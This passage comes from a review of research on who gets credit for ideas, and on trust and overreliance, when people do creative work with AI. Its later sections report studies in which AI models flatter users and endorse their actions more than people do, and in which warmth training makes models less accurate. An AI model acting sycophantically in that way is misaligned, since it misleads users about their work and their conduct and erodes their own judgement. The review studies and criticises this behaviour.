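When the chatbot supplied an idea and the person wrote it up, people did worse than chance at identifying whose idea it was, claiming about 62% of these ideas as their own. They also credited the AI with 36% of their own ideas when it had written the sentence, so vanity can't fully explain the errors.

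Many participants probably guessed an idea's source from the sentence. The test showed them the sentence but not the original idea, and by these figures the sentence's source affected their answers about the idea roughly as much as the idea's real source did. This weakens one of the researchers' recommendations, to use AI for both steps or for neither in order to remember sources better. Someone who has forgotten where an idea came from and guesses from the sentence will be right whenever both have the same source. Zindulka and colleagues also fitted a model that separates memory from guessing, and estimated that people remembered the source of only 39% of the ideas they recognised, compared with 62% of the sentences.

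People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Confidence averaged 85 out of 100 when people had written up their own ideas and 80 when they had written up the chatbot's, but accuracy was 55 percentage points lower for the chatbot's ideas. For those ideas, people were slightly more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

The true error rates may differ somewhat, because the record of sources was imperfect. In the AI condition, participants could only paste text from the chatbot and delete parts of it, so someone who typed their own idea into the chat and pasted back the reply would count as having used the AI's idea. Forty brief ideas produced in one paid session are also easier to confuse than, say, the plot of one's own novel. The study also had no human partner for comparison, although earlier research found that people unknowingly claim each other's ideas after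 brainstorming together.

The experiment did not measure trust, and these memory errors could raise or lower it. People who forget that the AI supplied a good idea lose a reason to trust it. But Zindulka and colleagues point out that people could also notice an AI's mistake, remember it as their own and think less of their own expertise. Their trust in the AI would then not fall, even though the mistake was a reason to trust it less.

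### Felt authorship and the use of AI text

Memory is less of a problem if people can judge the AI's contribution while still working. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) had 302 people write an argumentative essay in up to 30 minutes, with the language model GPT-4.1 in a panel beside the text. Before sending each new prompt, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the AI to support them and how confident they were that they could write the essay alone (their self-efficacy). At the end, they rated how much they felt like the author and how much control they had had.

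Trust rose by about 0.11 points per exchange with the AI, while self-efficacy fell by about 0.12. Park and colleagues suggest that trust rose because an essay has no correct answer to check against, so each fluent reply looks like another success. This is plausible, but they did not compare trust with the quality of the replies, which may have been good enough to justify the rise.

The researchers measured the AI's contribution by comparing each essay with everything the AI had written, except passages that only restated the participant's own material. They looked for shared three-word sequences, which reveal copying, and for similar meaning, which can reveal paraphrase. About 27% of participants finished with self-efficacy at least two points lower than they started. Compared with participants whose self-efficacy stayed stable, this group used more of the AI's wording and ideas, and felt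 less like the author and less in control.

The group that used more of the AI's text also felt less ownership, which suggests that people had some awareness of the AI's role. But a comparison of groups can't show how many individual writers misjudged their share. The copying measure is also flawed for this purpose because it records the share of the AI's text that ended up in the essay, not the share of the essay that came from the AI. If a writer requested three completely different drafts of similar length and submitted one unchanged, the overlap would be about a third, although the AI wrote the whole essay.

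Writers whose trust rose by two points or more did not differ from those with stable trust in their use of AI text or their sense of authorship. But the stable group began with an average trust of almost 6 out of 7, and anyone who started at 6 or 7 could not rise by two points. The comparison was therefore mostly between people who came to trust the AI and people who had trusted it all along, so it does not show that trust has no effect on how much AI text people use.

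### Do creative professionals understate the AI's role?

In *Who's driving?*, Vintar, Brglez and colleagues suspected that many professionals deceive themselves about how much control they have over work they do with AI. They analysed 125 interviews with designers, photographers, writers and other creative workers, which the AI company Anthropic had conducted using an AI interviewer and published. Some interviewees said they handed over a large part of their work to AI but insisted that they were fully in charge.

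The researchers had no access to the finished works or any logs, so they inferred the AI's actual role from the same interviews. In one analysis, they counted phrases such as "I make decisions" as human agency and phrases such as "I use AI" as AI agency. AI phrases were most common when people explained how AI fitted into their process, and human phrases became more common again when people said who drove the creative decisions. But the questions would produce this pattern even if everyone described their work accurately. A second analysis, which used a language model to compare a wider range of phrases by meaning, has the same weakness.

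The third method is more independent. Nine creative professionals read the interviews, with the answers about who was in charge removed, and estimated the AI's share of the work. On average they gave it 32% of the ideation and 24% of the authorship, although in a quarter of the interviews they gave it 40% or more of the authorship. These averages are compatible with most interviewees being in charge, but they are rough, because only one person judged each field and the judges understood the task differently. The design judge, for example, reasoned that an AI deserved no authorship because it cannot legally be an author.

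The researchers' own example of a large discrepancy shows how difficult these judgements are. A freelance photographer used Photoshop's AI to add red trim and an embroidered heart to a picture of a dress, which took 15 minutes instead of hours. The judge gave the AI 90% of both ideation and authorship, while the photographer claimed to be driving the creative decisions most of the time. But according to the interview, the client had asked for the trim and the heart, and the photographer had to direct the AI closely because the picture showed a real product. The AI did most of the execution, but it seems unlikely that it supplied 90% of the ideas.

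Vintar and colleagues conclude that their results "weakly support" the idea that professionals underestimate AI. Even this may overstate the evidence, because a person can make the decisions without producing the material. For example, an art director who rejects 99 generated images and prints the hundredth has made all the decisions, but the AI produced the picture. People also exaggerate their share of joint work with other people, partly because they are more familiar with their own efforts. To show that creative workers misjudge an AI's role, researchers would need records of the work as well as the workers' descriptions of it.

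### Why credit is not a measure of trust

People can know exactly what an AI did and still give it little credit. In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) asked 155 employees of a large technology company to imagine writing something at work with a partner. The partner was an "AI system" for about half of them and a colleague for the rest. Both groups assigned authorship for the same list of contributions, and the researchers converted their answers to scores from −3 (the participant is the sole author) to 3 (the partner is the sole author), with 0 for equal authorship.

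| What the partner does | Credit if AI | Credit if colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Adds new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Writes about as much as the participant | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Writes the full text on request | 2.05 | 2.70 |
| Writes a complete text without being asked | 2.48 | 2.04 |

The AI received significantly less credit for 11 of the 17 contributions and significantly more for none, excluding a check question in which the partner wrote nothing. The differences for new ideas and for a complete text written without a request could be due to chance.

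Participants' explanations suggest that they applied rules about who deserves credit. Some said a person has to start the work and answer for it, or that choosing a model and writing prompts deserves credit too. Others considered the AI a tool. One reasoned that attribution exists to decide who gets paid, and that machines do not get paid.

These results do not measure trust, because nothing about the partner's help was uncertain. The researchers specified each contribution and told participants to assume it was in the finished text. Participants did not use an AI or decide whether to accept its work. A person may trust a spelling checker completely and never think of naming it as an author. Credit can depend partly on quality, as one participant was less willing to call an AI an author if most of its text was inaccurate. But a low score could equally reflect a view about responsibility or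 effort.

What people declare can also differ from what they believe. In experiments by Fiona Draxler and colleagues, described by He and colleagues, people wrote postcards with help from an AI or another person. They were less likely to declare the AI's involvement than the other person's, even though they did not think they had authored the AI's text.

Someone can therefore trust an agent highly and still credit it too little, so low credit doesn't necessarily mean low trust. A novelist might ask the same agent for plot ideas every morning because it often supplies good ones, then put only their own name on the cover. If they wrote the scenes themselves, they may also sincerely remember most of those ideas as their own.

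### Logs of text and edits

The most direct record is a log of what the person types, pastes and deletes. Some writing software keeps one, and Zindulka and colleagues mention a system called HaLLMark that also stores the writer's prompts and the AI's contributions. Such logs are good evidence of where the words came from but can be misleading about the ideas. When participants in Zindulka and colleagues' study wrote a sentence about one of the chatbot's ideas, a keystroke log would have shown entirely human work. A log that included the earlier chat would at least show where the idea first appeared.

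Counting words also misses changes that are not textual. Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, studied audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening in a video. A describer can keep the AI's sentence but move it to a better moment. The researchers therefore created the Multi-Dimensional Contribution Index, which calculates how much of each AI-written clip survives editing:

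Retention = 0.45 × text + 0.45 × timing + 0.05 × playback + 0.05 × voice

Each component is 1 if the editor leaves that aspect unchanged and falls towards 0 the more the editor changes it. The text component combines wording, meaning and style. A deleted clip has a retention of 0, and a clip that the editor adds counts as fully human. The AI's overall share is the average across all these clips, weighted by length.

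When thirty beginners edited drafts, the AI's share averaged 93% for good drafts and 67% for poor ones. The 67% figure probably understates the editors' work. If an editor replaces every word of a clip with something unrelated but leaves the timing, playback and voice alone, the formula still puts the AI's share of that clip at 55% (0.45 + 0.05 + 0.05). The researchers chose these weights themselves and say that more data could improve them.

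The index also correlated with the time people spent editing (0.71), slightly more strongly than a simple count of text changes did (0.68). This is evidence that it measures effort, which is different from the importance of a contribution. For example, correcting "45 degrees" to "90 degrees" in an origami tutorial barely changes the index, even though it prevents a blind viewer from folding the paper wrongly. Deleting a dozen repetitive clips changes it much more but takes little judgement.

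Only one of 13 editors made that correction. A high AI share can therefore mean either that the editor checked a good draft and approved it or that they missed its mistakes. The index measures how much the AI contributed, so researchers need a separate measure of quality to tell these cases apart.

### Ideas that leave no text

Other methods try to record where the content came from. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) presents CoTrace, which analyses conversations between a person and an AI. A language model identifies the outcomes they are working towards and splits each message into small actions. It then labels the speaker of each action as a shaper (who proposes goals, ideas or requirements), an executor (who carries them out) or neither. If they were writing a detective story, whoever suggested that the narrator is the murderer would be a shaper, and whoever wrote the confession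 scene would be an executor. Someone using an edit log would credit most of that scene to whoever typed it.

This is closer to what people usually mean by having an idea, but it works only if someone saves the conversation and the language model labels it correctly. It also misses thinking outside the conversation. If an agent's rejected suggestion gives a writer a better idea an hour later, the transcript will show only that the writer proposed it.

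Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Value Over Language Model*, estimate, without a transcript, how much of a finished document a language model could have produced from the task description alone. Their method extracts the document's content, for example as a list of claims, and has the model rebuild the document from that list. It also has the model write a baseline document from the task description and rebuild it in the same way. It then measures how improbable each rebuilt text is under the model, given only the task. If the original's content is more improbable than the baseline's, the method removes some of the original's content and repeats the comparison. The score is the fraction it has to remove before the difference disappears. If a document contains ten claims and eight must be removed, the score is 0.8.

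The method scores only text the model has rebuilt, so a person who supplies a detailed argument and has an AI write it up can still score highly. In tests on news articles, peer reviews and argumentative essays, it separated documents with human ideas from those an AI wrote from a generic request. Paraphrasing a document or translating it into another language and back made little difference.

However, content that a model would not produce from a short request may still have come from an AI. A writer and an agent might develop a strange plot over 40 messages, with the agent supplying the strangest parts. The writer would get credit for all of it, but almost none for an obvious idea they had independently. Surprising content can also be false or dull, so the score measures originality relative to a particular model, not quality.

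Visual displays let people inspect the record and dispute it. In *Who Shaped What?*, Sahni, Dierk and colleagues (2026) built Roop, an image editor that links each part of a picture to the history of its changes. Twenty people each edited one picture by making their own requests and another with Roop suggesting changes. Fourteen felt they had made a smaller share of the creative contribution when Roop made suggestions. The pictures and goals also differed between the two tasks, which may explain some of this result.

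Participants then marked which parts of the AI-suggested picture were mainly their own, mainly the AI's or shared. They saw Roop's heat map only after doing this. The map colours each region by how much the person had interacted with the AI over it. It adds up chat messages, previews, requests for similar options, rejections and acceptances, and ranks the regions within each picture. Any edit that a person starts by painting over an area automatically gets the highest score.

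The history reminded people of things they had forgotten, and one participant decided that some buildings were more of a joint effort than they had first thought. But activity did not always match contribution. One participant argued with the AI repeatedly about a road, gave up and accepted its version. The map showed a lot of human involvement, but the participant still considered the road the AI's work. Another asked for zombies without having a particular kind in mind, so the AI determined what they looked like.

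What the AI generates in one part of a picture can also influence a person's choices about another. A participant chose yellow boots after the AI had generated a yellow dress, and still considered the boots their own decision. A log can show that the dress came first, but not how much it influenced the choice. *Nobody Did This* (Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a research workshop, argues that this problem is fundamental because a log cannot show whether a way of framing the work was the person's or the agent's if the two were never separate while the idea was forming, as may be the case. The proposal offers no data, and its claim is more convincing for the boots than for an idea that one side clearly states first in a chat, where it is too strong.

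### Would people remember a human-like agent's ideas better?

None of these studies varied the AI's human-like cues. Zindulka and colleagues used a plain chatbot, and Park and colleagues say they did not investigate the AI's tone. He and colleagues compared an AI with a human colleague, which changes the partner, not how human-like the AI is. Sahni and colleagues varied whether the AI made suggestions, and Do and colleagues varied the quality of its drafts. We therefore don't know whether people would give a talking agent more credit than a silent one for the same sketch.

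A voice or a face might help people remember what an agent contributed. Zindulka and colleagues draw on a theory that people use details such as sights, sounds and feelings to work out where a memory came from. They suggest giving AI material distinctive colours or animations so that people can recall its source. A distinctive voice might do the same, because a designer may remember hearing the cartoon pencil offer an idea. If so, the cue that makes an agent seem more reliable could also help people remember its work more accurately. But a friendly agent might also draw people into longer exchanges in which it is harder to tell who had which idea.

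Researchers could help settle this by repeating the memory experiment and giving the agent a voice and a name for half the participants. Both groups would need to receive the same mix of good and poor ideas, and rate their trust in the agent before and after the week's delay. The researchers could then see whether people forget an agent's failures as readily as its successes, and whether the voice and name affect how much they forget of either.

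## Overreliance in creative work: interviews, workplace accounts and experiments

A human-like cue could harm creative work by making the agent seem reliable, so that the user checks its contributions less carefully and leaves in errors or bland ideas they would otherwise have caught. No study appears to have examined all of these steps together in creative work.

The evidence that cues raise trust is mixed, as the PenPal and six-country experiments show. There is even less evidence that the extra trust makes people check less. Neither Kulms and Kopp's puzzle game nor the essay-writing study *Authorship Drift* showed that greater trust led people to rely more on what they were offered. It is more plausible that careless checking makes the work worse, although the loss may be small if the agent's contributions are mostly good.

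People may also rely too much on an agent because they are in a hurry, inexperienced or not very interested in the task. Interviews can reveal these reasons, but they can't show how much a human-like cue affects reliance.

### Comic authors who handed over their drafts

In *I'm not thinking anymore, just following the path*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) watched 16 digital comic authors draft a comic about school. Participants used ChatGPT to develop a storyline and design a main character, then used the image generator Midjourney to draw the character. The researchers rated each participant's delegation to the AI on a five-level scale, from accepting everything it produced to not using it. At every step, at least half the participants accepted the AI's work whole or with slight changes.

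The researchers also asked the authors after each step how much they would delegate to AI in future. Of the 48 answers (16 authors at three steps), 28 differed from what the author had just done, and in 23 of those the author planned to delegate less. In nine cases, an author who had accepted most or all of the AI's work planned to use AI only to evaluate their own ideas, or not at all. The researchers did not follow up to see whether the authors kept to these plans.

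The study explains why authors wanted to cut back on AI better than it explains why they delegated work to it. They liked its speed and its suggestions for reference material, and some hoped it would take over tedious work such as outlining and colouring. But the researchers had also asked them to use AI at every step, chosen the topic and set limits of 10 or 15 minutes, which they could ask to extend. An author might be much more willing to let AI do the work on a practice comic than on a series published under their own name.

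The most common reason for cutting back was the effort of rewording prompts, which came up 13 times. Loss of agency and unoriginal output came up 10 times each. One author found the process convenient but uncomfortable, because "I didn't use my creativity at all".

Kim and colleagues use these complaints to define trust as an expectation that minimal prompts will produce original ideas that fit the author's intention. The authors who complained did not define trust this way themselves. Including minimal prompts in the definition mixes trust with convenience, since an illustrator can be confident of getting a good picture eventually and still find it quicker to draw one.

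The researchers found overtrust in seven authors at the storyline step and four at the character-design step. They measured it by comparing how much an author relied on the AI's output with how good the author thought it was. By this measure, an author who knowingly submits a mediocre AI storyline overtrusts the AI, even if they only ran out of time or didn't care enough to fix it. The study did not vary any human-like cue, so it can't show whether one would have made authors delegate more.

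### What workers and design teams describe

*How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups held with 30 American technology workers in late 2023. One content manager described how trust might reduce checking. The manager said that a chatbot's errors are harder to notice because it "just answers like a person", and that someone who isn't careful will "just run with it".

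The manager's example was a suggested blog article about cleaning a microwave's filter. The idea sounds sensible, but the manager said people can only throw these filters away. Many microwaves have a grease filter that can be washed and a charcoal one that needs replacing, so the suggestion was partly right. An editor needs to know about microwaves to recognise this, regardless of how the chatbot talks. The manager had spotted the problem, so the example shows a risk rather than actual harm.

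These workers used "humanlike" broadly, to cover fluent grammar, humour, the ability to do human tasks and even common comma mistakes. This makes it hard to turn their accounts into advice for designers about humanlike cues. A designer can remove a face or an apology, but fluent prose is much of what people want from a writing assistant.

For *Generative AI in Training and Coaching*, Komar, Heidelmann and Schaaff (2025) interviewed five German trainers and coaches who use AI to make learning materials. They warn that an AI's competent and approachable manner could lead to "uncritical adoption" of its output, but do not report that any of the five did this. One trainer described going into a "reviewer mindset", and another said the output was not always reliable. A coach sometimes preferred to create material by hand because adapting the AI's version to their own style took too long.

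Komar and colleagues also asked each participant how they would request a picture of a flipchart with certain words on it. They conclude that people who see AI as more human write looser prompts and so give it more creative freedom. But the coach rated highest for anthropomorphism said in the interview that they preferred a clear separation between humans and machines, and a trainer rated low found the AI's human traits pleasant. The researchers seem to have judged anthropomorphism partly from the prompts, which would make their conclusion circular.

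The workshop in *When Teams Embrace AI* suggests that people can rely on an AI without trusting it much. Its 18 participants, all students or recent graduates, worked in pairs on a stage design inspired by a Dylan Thomas poem. They tended to trust their human partner more than the AI and asked that partner to judge the AI's output. One said the AI's results would seem more reliable if another person could check them too.

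Yet the researchers also report that participants tended to follow the AI's suggestions and missed chances to explore the task further. Most saw the AI as a tool, so they are unlikely to have followed it because it seemed human. They probably followed it because, as the researchers also suggest, most had little experience of stage design and lacked confidence. The researchers think that having a human partner reduced reliance on the AI. This is plausible, but the workshop could not test it because nobody worked alone.

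### Agents that take the user's side

An AI agent's agreement with users may be a greater risk than its face or voice, because agreement changes what the agent tells people about their work. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery *sycophancy*. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 AI models, when asked for personal advice, endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did.

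They then ran two experiments to see how this affects users. In one, 804 people imagined they had written an online post about a dispute. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and participants read an AI response that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that either supported or criticised them. The table shows how much higher average ratings were for the supportive AI.

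| Increase with the supportive AI | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | 9% | 9% |
| Trust in its performance | 6% | 8% |
| Trust in its morals | 6% | 9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | 13% | 13% |

Trust in performance is close to perceived reliability, since its items measure whether people see the AI as dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous. In the imagined disputes, the extra trust was undeserved if the forum's verdict was right. The supportive AI also made people more confident that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

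Part of the difference may come from the critical AI's harshness. In the live conversations, it was told to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, and eight rounds of this would lower most people's opinion of an adviser. A third version of the AI that weighed both sides would have shown how much of the difference came from flattery.

The experiment with imagined disputes also varied the AI's manner separately from its verdict. Some responses sounded like a close friend, with phrases such as "I'm here for you", and others were more machine-like. Cheng and colleagues report that the friendly style affected people's trust in the AI's morals, but they found no effect on people's judgement of the dispute or their trust in the AI's performance. The published coefficients suggest that friendliness raised moral trust by about 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 7 when the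 AI disagreed with the user, but not when it agreed. A friendly manner may therefore make criticism easier to accept, which would be useful in a writing partner.

These experiments did not involve creative work, but a novelist asking whether a chapter works is in a similar position to someone asking whether they behaved well. Both hope for a particular answer and cannot look up the right one. A writing agent that praises every chapter could therefore gain trust in the same way.

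### Training a model to be warm

PenPal's sketches already existed, so its friendly script could not make them worse. A language model produces both the style and the content of its answers, so changing one can affect the other. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this with five models from 2024. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses in a warmer style, instructing it to preserve the meaning and facts, and trained the models on the rewritten responses. They then asked the original and warm models questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

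On average, the warm models were wrong 7.4 percentage points more often. The increase ranged from 4.9 points for general knowledge to 8.6 for medicine. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and about 12 when the user expressed sadness. Most of these figures are at or below the low end of the 10 to 30 point range in the paper's abstract, but they are still large for answers about medicine.

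Training itself does not seem to have caused the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and the cold models mostly did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, though the smallest did worse on one. A developer who ran only those tests could easily miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without extra training, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

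In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, warmth raised trust. If warmth also lowers accuracy, a warmer product could become more trusted but less reliable. Nobody has shown both effects in one creative system, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure users' trust. Their main tests used questions with correct answers, but a request for a plot twist has no correct answer. Making a model warmer might not worsen its plot ideas but could make its opinion of a weak chapter less reliable.

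### An AI that argues back

If agreement encourages overreliance, disagreement might reduce it. In *When AI Says No*, Bouter and Saunders asked 22 people to write three endings for an unfinished story. A language model gave feedback on each ending, either as a devil's advocate or in a conforming style, and everyone then wrote three more. Three experts ranked the new endings by creativity.

Endings written with the dissenting AI ranked higher on average, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.111). This p-value is one-sided, so it counts only differences in the direction the researchers predicted, and the usual two-sided value would be about twice as large. Only one of the three experts' rankings showed a significant difference. The experts did not rank the endings people had written before the feedback, so the group with the dissenting AI may have contained better writers.

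People found the conforming AI easier to use (p = 0.050). Those with the dissenting AI reported somewhat more anxiety (p = 0.079), but neither this difference nor the difference in how much people intended to use the system was significant. Bouter and Saunders conclude that people would adopt either version equally readily, which is too strong a conclusion for a study of 22 people.

The experiment did not measure trust or how much of the feedback people used, so it can't show whether dissent reduces overreliance. Dissent could also cause another kind of overreliance, because an agent instructed to find fault will criticise good endings as well as bad ones, and a writer who trusts it may abandon the best one.

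### Errors, lost voice and private material

Errors that users accept are the easiest harm to document. In Do and colleagues' origami tutorial, for example, most editors missed a wrong angle. We don't know whether a friendlier assistant would have made those editors less careful.

A writer can also lose their own voice without accepting anything false. One comic author found the AI's setting "basic", and two worried that other users would get similar output. A marketing worker in the focus groups feared that AI text would fill the internet and lead to "more and more sameness". These accounts come from people who noticed the problem, and those who don't may be most at risk. Researchers could measure the loss by checking whether an author's AI-assisted work is more like other people's than their earlier work was.

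A public relations worker in the same study was also concerned about private material. They did not want OpenAI to train its models on their campaigns, and their company had no policy on this. The concern applies equally to a plain text interface. A friendly AI partner might lead people to share more private material, such as an unpublished plot or a client's plans, but Díaz and colleagues did not test this.

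Finally, designers may use human-like cues to gain more trust than their product's reliability justifies, since adding an apology is much easier than improving the ideas it produces. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to remove flattery because it brings users back, and that training models on users' ratings can reinforce it. In their experiments, people preferred a supportive AI to a critical one, but this was measured after only a single session. A writer may tire of an agent's praise after editors reject three manuscripts it had praised. Developers do sometimes address the problem. OpenAI, for example, withdrew a version of GPT-4o over concerns about sycophancy.

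### The case for human-like design

Conversation with AI makes some creative work easier. The content manager with the microwave example also valued going back and forth with a chatbot to change a text in small steps, as they would with another person. One of the trainers liked not having to memorise a coding language, and used AI to organise ideas when there were no colleagues to discuss them with. People can get these practical benefits without overestimating the AI.

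The literature review behind Rezwana and Ford's communication framework also reports that warmth can make users more satisfied and that an agent with a body can make them feel more as if they are collaborating. According to the review, combining a voice, dialogue and facial expressions can give people a more accurate idea of what an AI is like. Human-like design may therefore improve calibration in some cases.

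The most important benefit for creative work could be persistence. Someone who enjoys an agent's company might write a fifth draft instead of stopping at the second, and the work could improve even if the agent's ideas were no better than a silent agent's. The PenPal participant who paid more attention to the talking version hints at this, but none of the creative studies described here counted drafts or followed a project long enough to test it.

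Engagement alone is a poor measure of success, though. The 13% increase in people's willingness to return to a supportive AI would look like a benefit in a study that measured only engagement. To show that human-like design helps, researchers would need to find that people keep working and that independent judges prefer the results.

### Design responses and the evidence for them

Rezwana and Ford's Framework for AI Communication (FAICO) covers the channel an AI agent uses, such as speech or text, the type and tone of its messages, whether it communicates without being asked, and whether it does so during the work or afterwards. Their shorter paper adds how detailed explanations should be. They also propose turning the framework into cards for designers and a settings panel for users. A designer working with the AI could use the panel to get spoken suggestions while brainstorming and written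 feedback later.

The shorter paper states that FAICO "currently lacks empirical validation". Focus group participants in the longer paper preferred two-way feedback to one-way communication from the AI, but the focus groups don't show whether agents designed with FAICO reduce overreliance.

FAICO also focuses mainly on user experience, which can conflict with matching trust to the agent's ability. The review notes that an AI that admits uncertainty may lose some of the user's trust. A designer trying to maximize trust would therefore hide the uncertainty, even though showing it would help users judge how far to trust the agent.

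Kim and colleagues suggest making authors pause and think before the AI creates anything. They cite research by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which such interventions reduced overreliance in AI-assisted decisions, but they did not test the idea with comic authors. They also suggest encouraging authors to delegate more when the AI is confident. That advice seems less suitable for creative work, because a model may be most confident about the most predictable plot.

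Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's responses. This is promising because friendliness seemed to make disagreement more acceptable in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, but Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether a model trained this way would stay accurate. Cheng and colleagues suggest informing users through disclaimers and education about sycophancy, but they did not test this either.

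Researchers have done more to test user control. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people a chatbot with sliders for eight personality traits, such as vibrancy and subservience. Participants talked to it about stress, a nightmare and leading a team, and could adjust its personality as they went. They valued the control, saw the chatbot as more human-like and reported greater trust. However, there was no separate group using a chatbot with a fixed personality for comparison. The study also covered support conversations, not creative work.

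Greater trust could be a sign that user control increases overreliance, so it is not evidence that control prevents it. A writer who wants tougher criticism could make the AI less subservient, but the sycophancy experiments suggest that many people would prefer to make it more subservient.

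## Measuring whether trust fits contribution in a creative team

To find out whether people trust a creative agent too much, researchers have to compare the quality of its suggestions with what users think of the agent or what they do with the suggestions. The usual questionnaires measure only what users think.

### What the questionnaires measure

The table compares four questionnaires that researchers have used with creative or conversational agents.

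| Questionnaire | What people rate | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in Automation, modified for AI | Statements about AI systems, their developers and the user's own understanding | "AI systems work reliably"; "Developers of AI systems are trustworthy" |
| Partner Modelling Questionnaire | Where the agent falls between pairs of opposites | Dependable or unreliable; warm or cold; spontaneous or predetermined |
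| Artificial Social Agent questionnaire | The encounter as a whole | Trust, engagement, acceptance |
| Creativity Support Index, modified | The system's help with creative work | Exploration, enjoyment, whether the AI felt like a partner |

Jayasiriwardene and colleagues gave people a 17-item version of the Trust in Automation scale before they used the chatbot with the adjustable personality. Some items come close to measuring perceived reliability, such as "I can rely on AI systems", but others are about developers' motives or the user's experience with similar systems, so a person's score can rise with experience alone. Agreeing that AI systems "are prone to occasional errors" lowers the trust score, even though this is true of all current AI systems. The average was 3.57 out of 5 before the study and 3.85 after it, but people rated AI systems in general the first time and this chatbot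 the second, so the difference doesn't reflect only a change in trust.

*The Partner Modelling Questionnaire*, which Yin and colleagues used to compare their writing assistants as dialogue partners, is better at separating reliability from charm. Doyle, Gessinger and colleagues (2023) developed it for voice assistants without a body. Its 18 pairs of opposites form three groups: competence and dependability, human-likeness, and flexibility. This structure fitted the answers of two samples, of 117 and 254 people, and scores were fairly stable when people answered again weeks later.

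The competence and dependability group is the closest of these measures to perceived reliability. The total score is less useful because it includes human-likeness, so a warmer manner can raise an agent's score without making it seem more dependable. Even the dependability items may not suit all creative work, because they give higher scores to consistent and precise agents, and an inconsistent, imprecise one might be a better partner for writing surrealist poetry.

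The Artificial Social Agent questionnaire, which Yin and colleagues also used, combines trust with other qualities in its total score. An agent that people enjoy but don't rely on could therefore score the same as one they find dull but dependable.

The Creativity Support Index originally measured collaboration with statements about other people, such as "The system allowed other people to work with me easily". Rezwana and Maher replaced these with statements about communication and partnership, which suit an AI better, but the AI's designer can raise both scores without improving the sketches. The closest the index comes to measuring the quality of the work is users' own rating of whether the results were worth the effort.

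Trust is calibrated when it matches the AI's actual contribution, and each of these questionnaires measures at most one of the two. Suppose two novelists rate their AI agents 6 out of 7 for dependability. If nine in ten of the first agent's suggestions are good but only three in ten of the second's are, the same score reflects reasonable trust in the first case and overtrust in the second.

A rating of 6 out of 7 also has no clear equivalent as a proportion of good suggestions. Researchers could instead ask, "Out of the agent's next ten suggestions, how many do you expect to improve your story?" If a writer says eight and independent judges find that five do, the writer is expecting too much. But the answer covers all ten suggestions together, so a writer could correctly predict five and still accept the five that don't improve the story.

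People's statements about their reliance are also only a rough guide to their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so their statements accounted for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance through behaviour. They point out that people can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

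### Trust in agents that people have only seen

Many studies of human-like design don't let people work with the agent. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of trust and the uncanny valley, a proposed dip in people's liking for agents that seem almost but not quite human. In 42, people judged agents only from material such as pictures, videos or transcripts. Forty-six measured trust or related qualities only by asking people about them.

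The other seven studies recorded behaviour, but in five of them people still had no real interaction with the agent. In the remaining two, people played a game with an agent in real time, but the researchers assessed its competence rather than people's trust in it. So none of the 53 studies measured trust through behaviour during a live encounter.

Alipour and colleagues consider an experiment by Mathur and Reichling perhaps the strongest evidence that eeriness reduces trust. People looked at still pictures of robot faces and decided how much virtual money to entrust to each robot. They entrusted less to robots whose faces fell into the uncanny valley. This is good evidence about first impressions, but the robots did no work, so trust can't be compared with contribution. Someone who writes with an agent sees a series of suggestions, which may soon affect trust more than the agent's face does.

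Only one of the 53 studies had a design setting. The review covers research on the uncanny valley, so its proportions may not hold for research on trust in general. However, Abramson and colleagues also found that most of the studies they reviewed relied on what people said.

### Setting up a better test

A test of calibration should vary the human-like cues and the quality of the suggestions independently, and record what people do with each suggestion. Suppose participants complete a detective story with ten lines missing. For each gap, they write a line, see the agent's suggestion and then decide on a final line. Half the participants see the suggestions in a plain panel. The others get them from an agent that has a name and a voice and apologises whenever they reject one.

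The researchers should prepare the suggestions in advance so that both groups see the same ones. Judges rate them before the experiment, and the researchers keep those that are clearly good or clearly poor. The poor ones, such as a line that contradicts an earlier clue, still need to be plausible, because nearly everyone would reject gibberish regardless of the agent's manner. Each participant sees a random mixture of good and poor suggestions.

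Both agents also need the same functions, unlike the two versions of PenPal, whose functions differed. The human-like agent's manner must not reveal the quality of its suggestions, whereas the informative voice in Carter and colleagues' ship experiment did.

Participants write their own line first because this shows what they would have done without help. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) explains that when someone's final answer matches the AI's, the AI may have persuaded them, or they may have agreed from the start. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked participants for a first answer.

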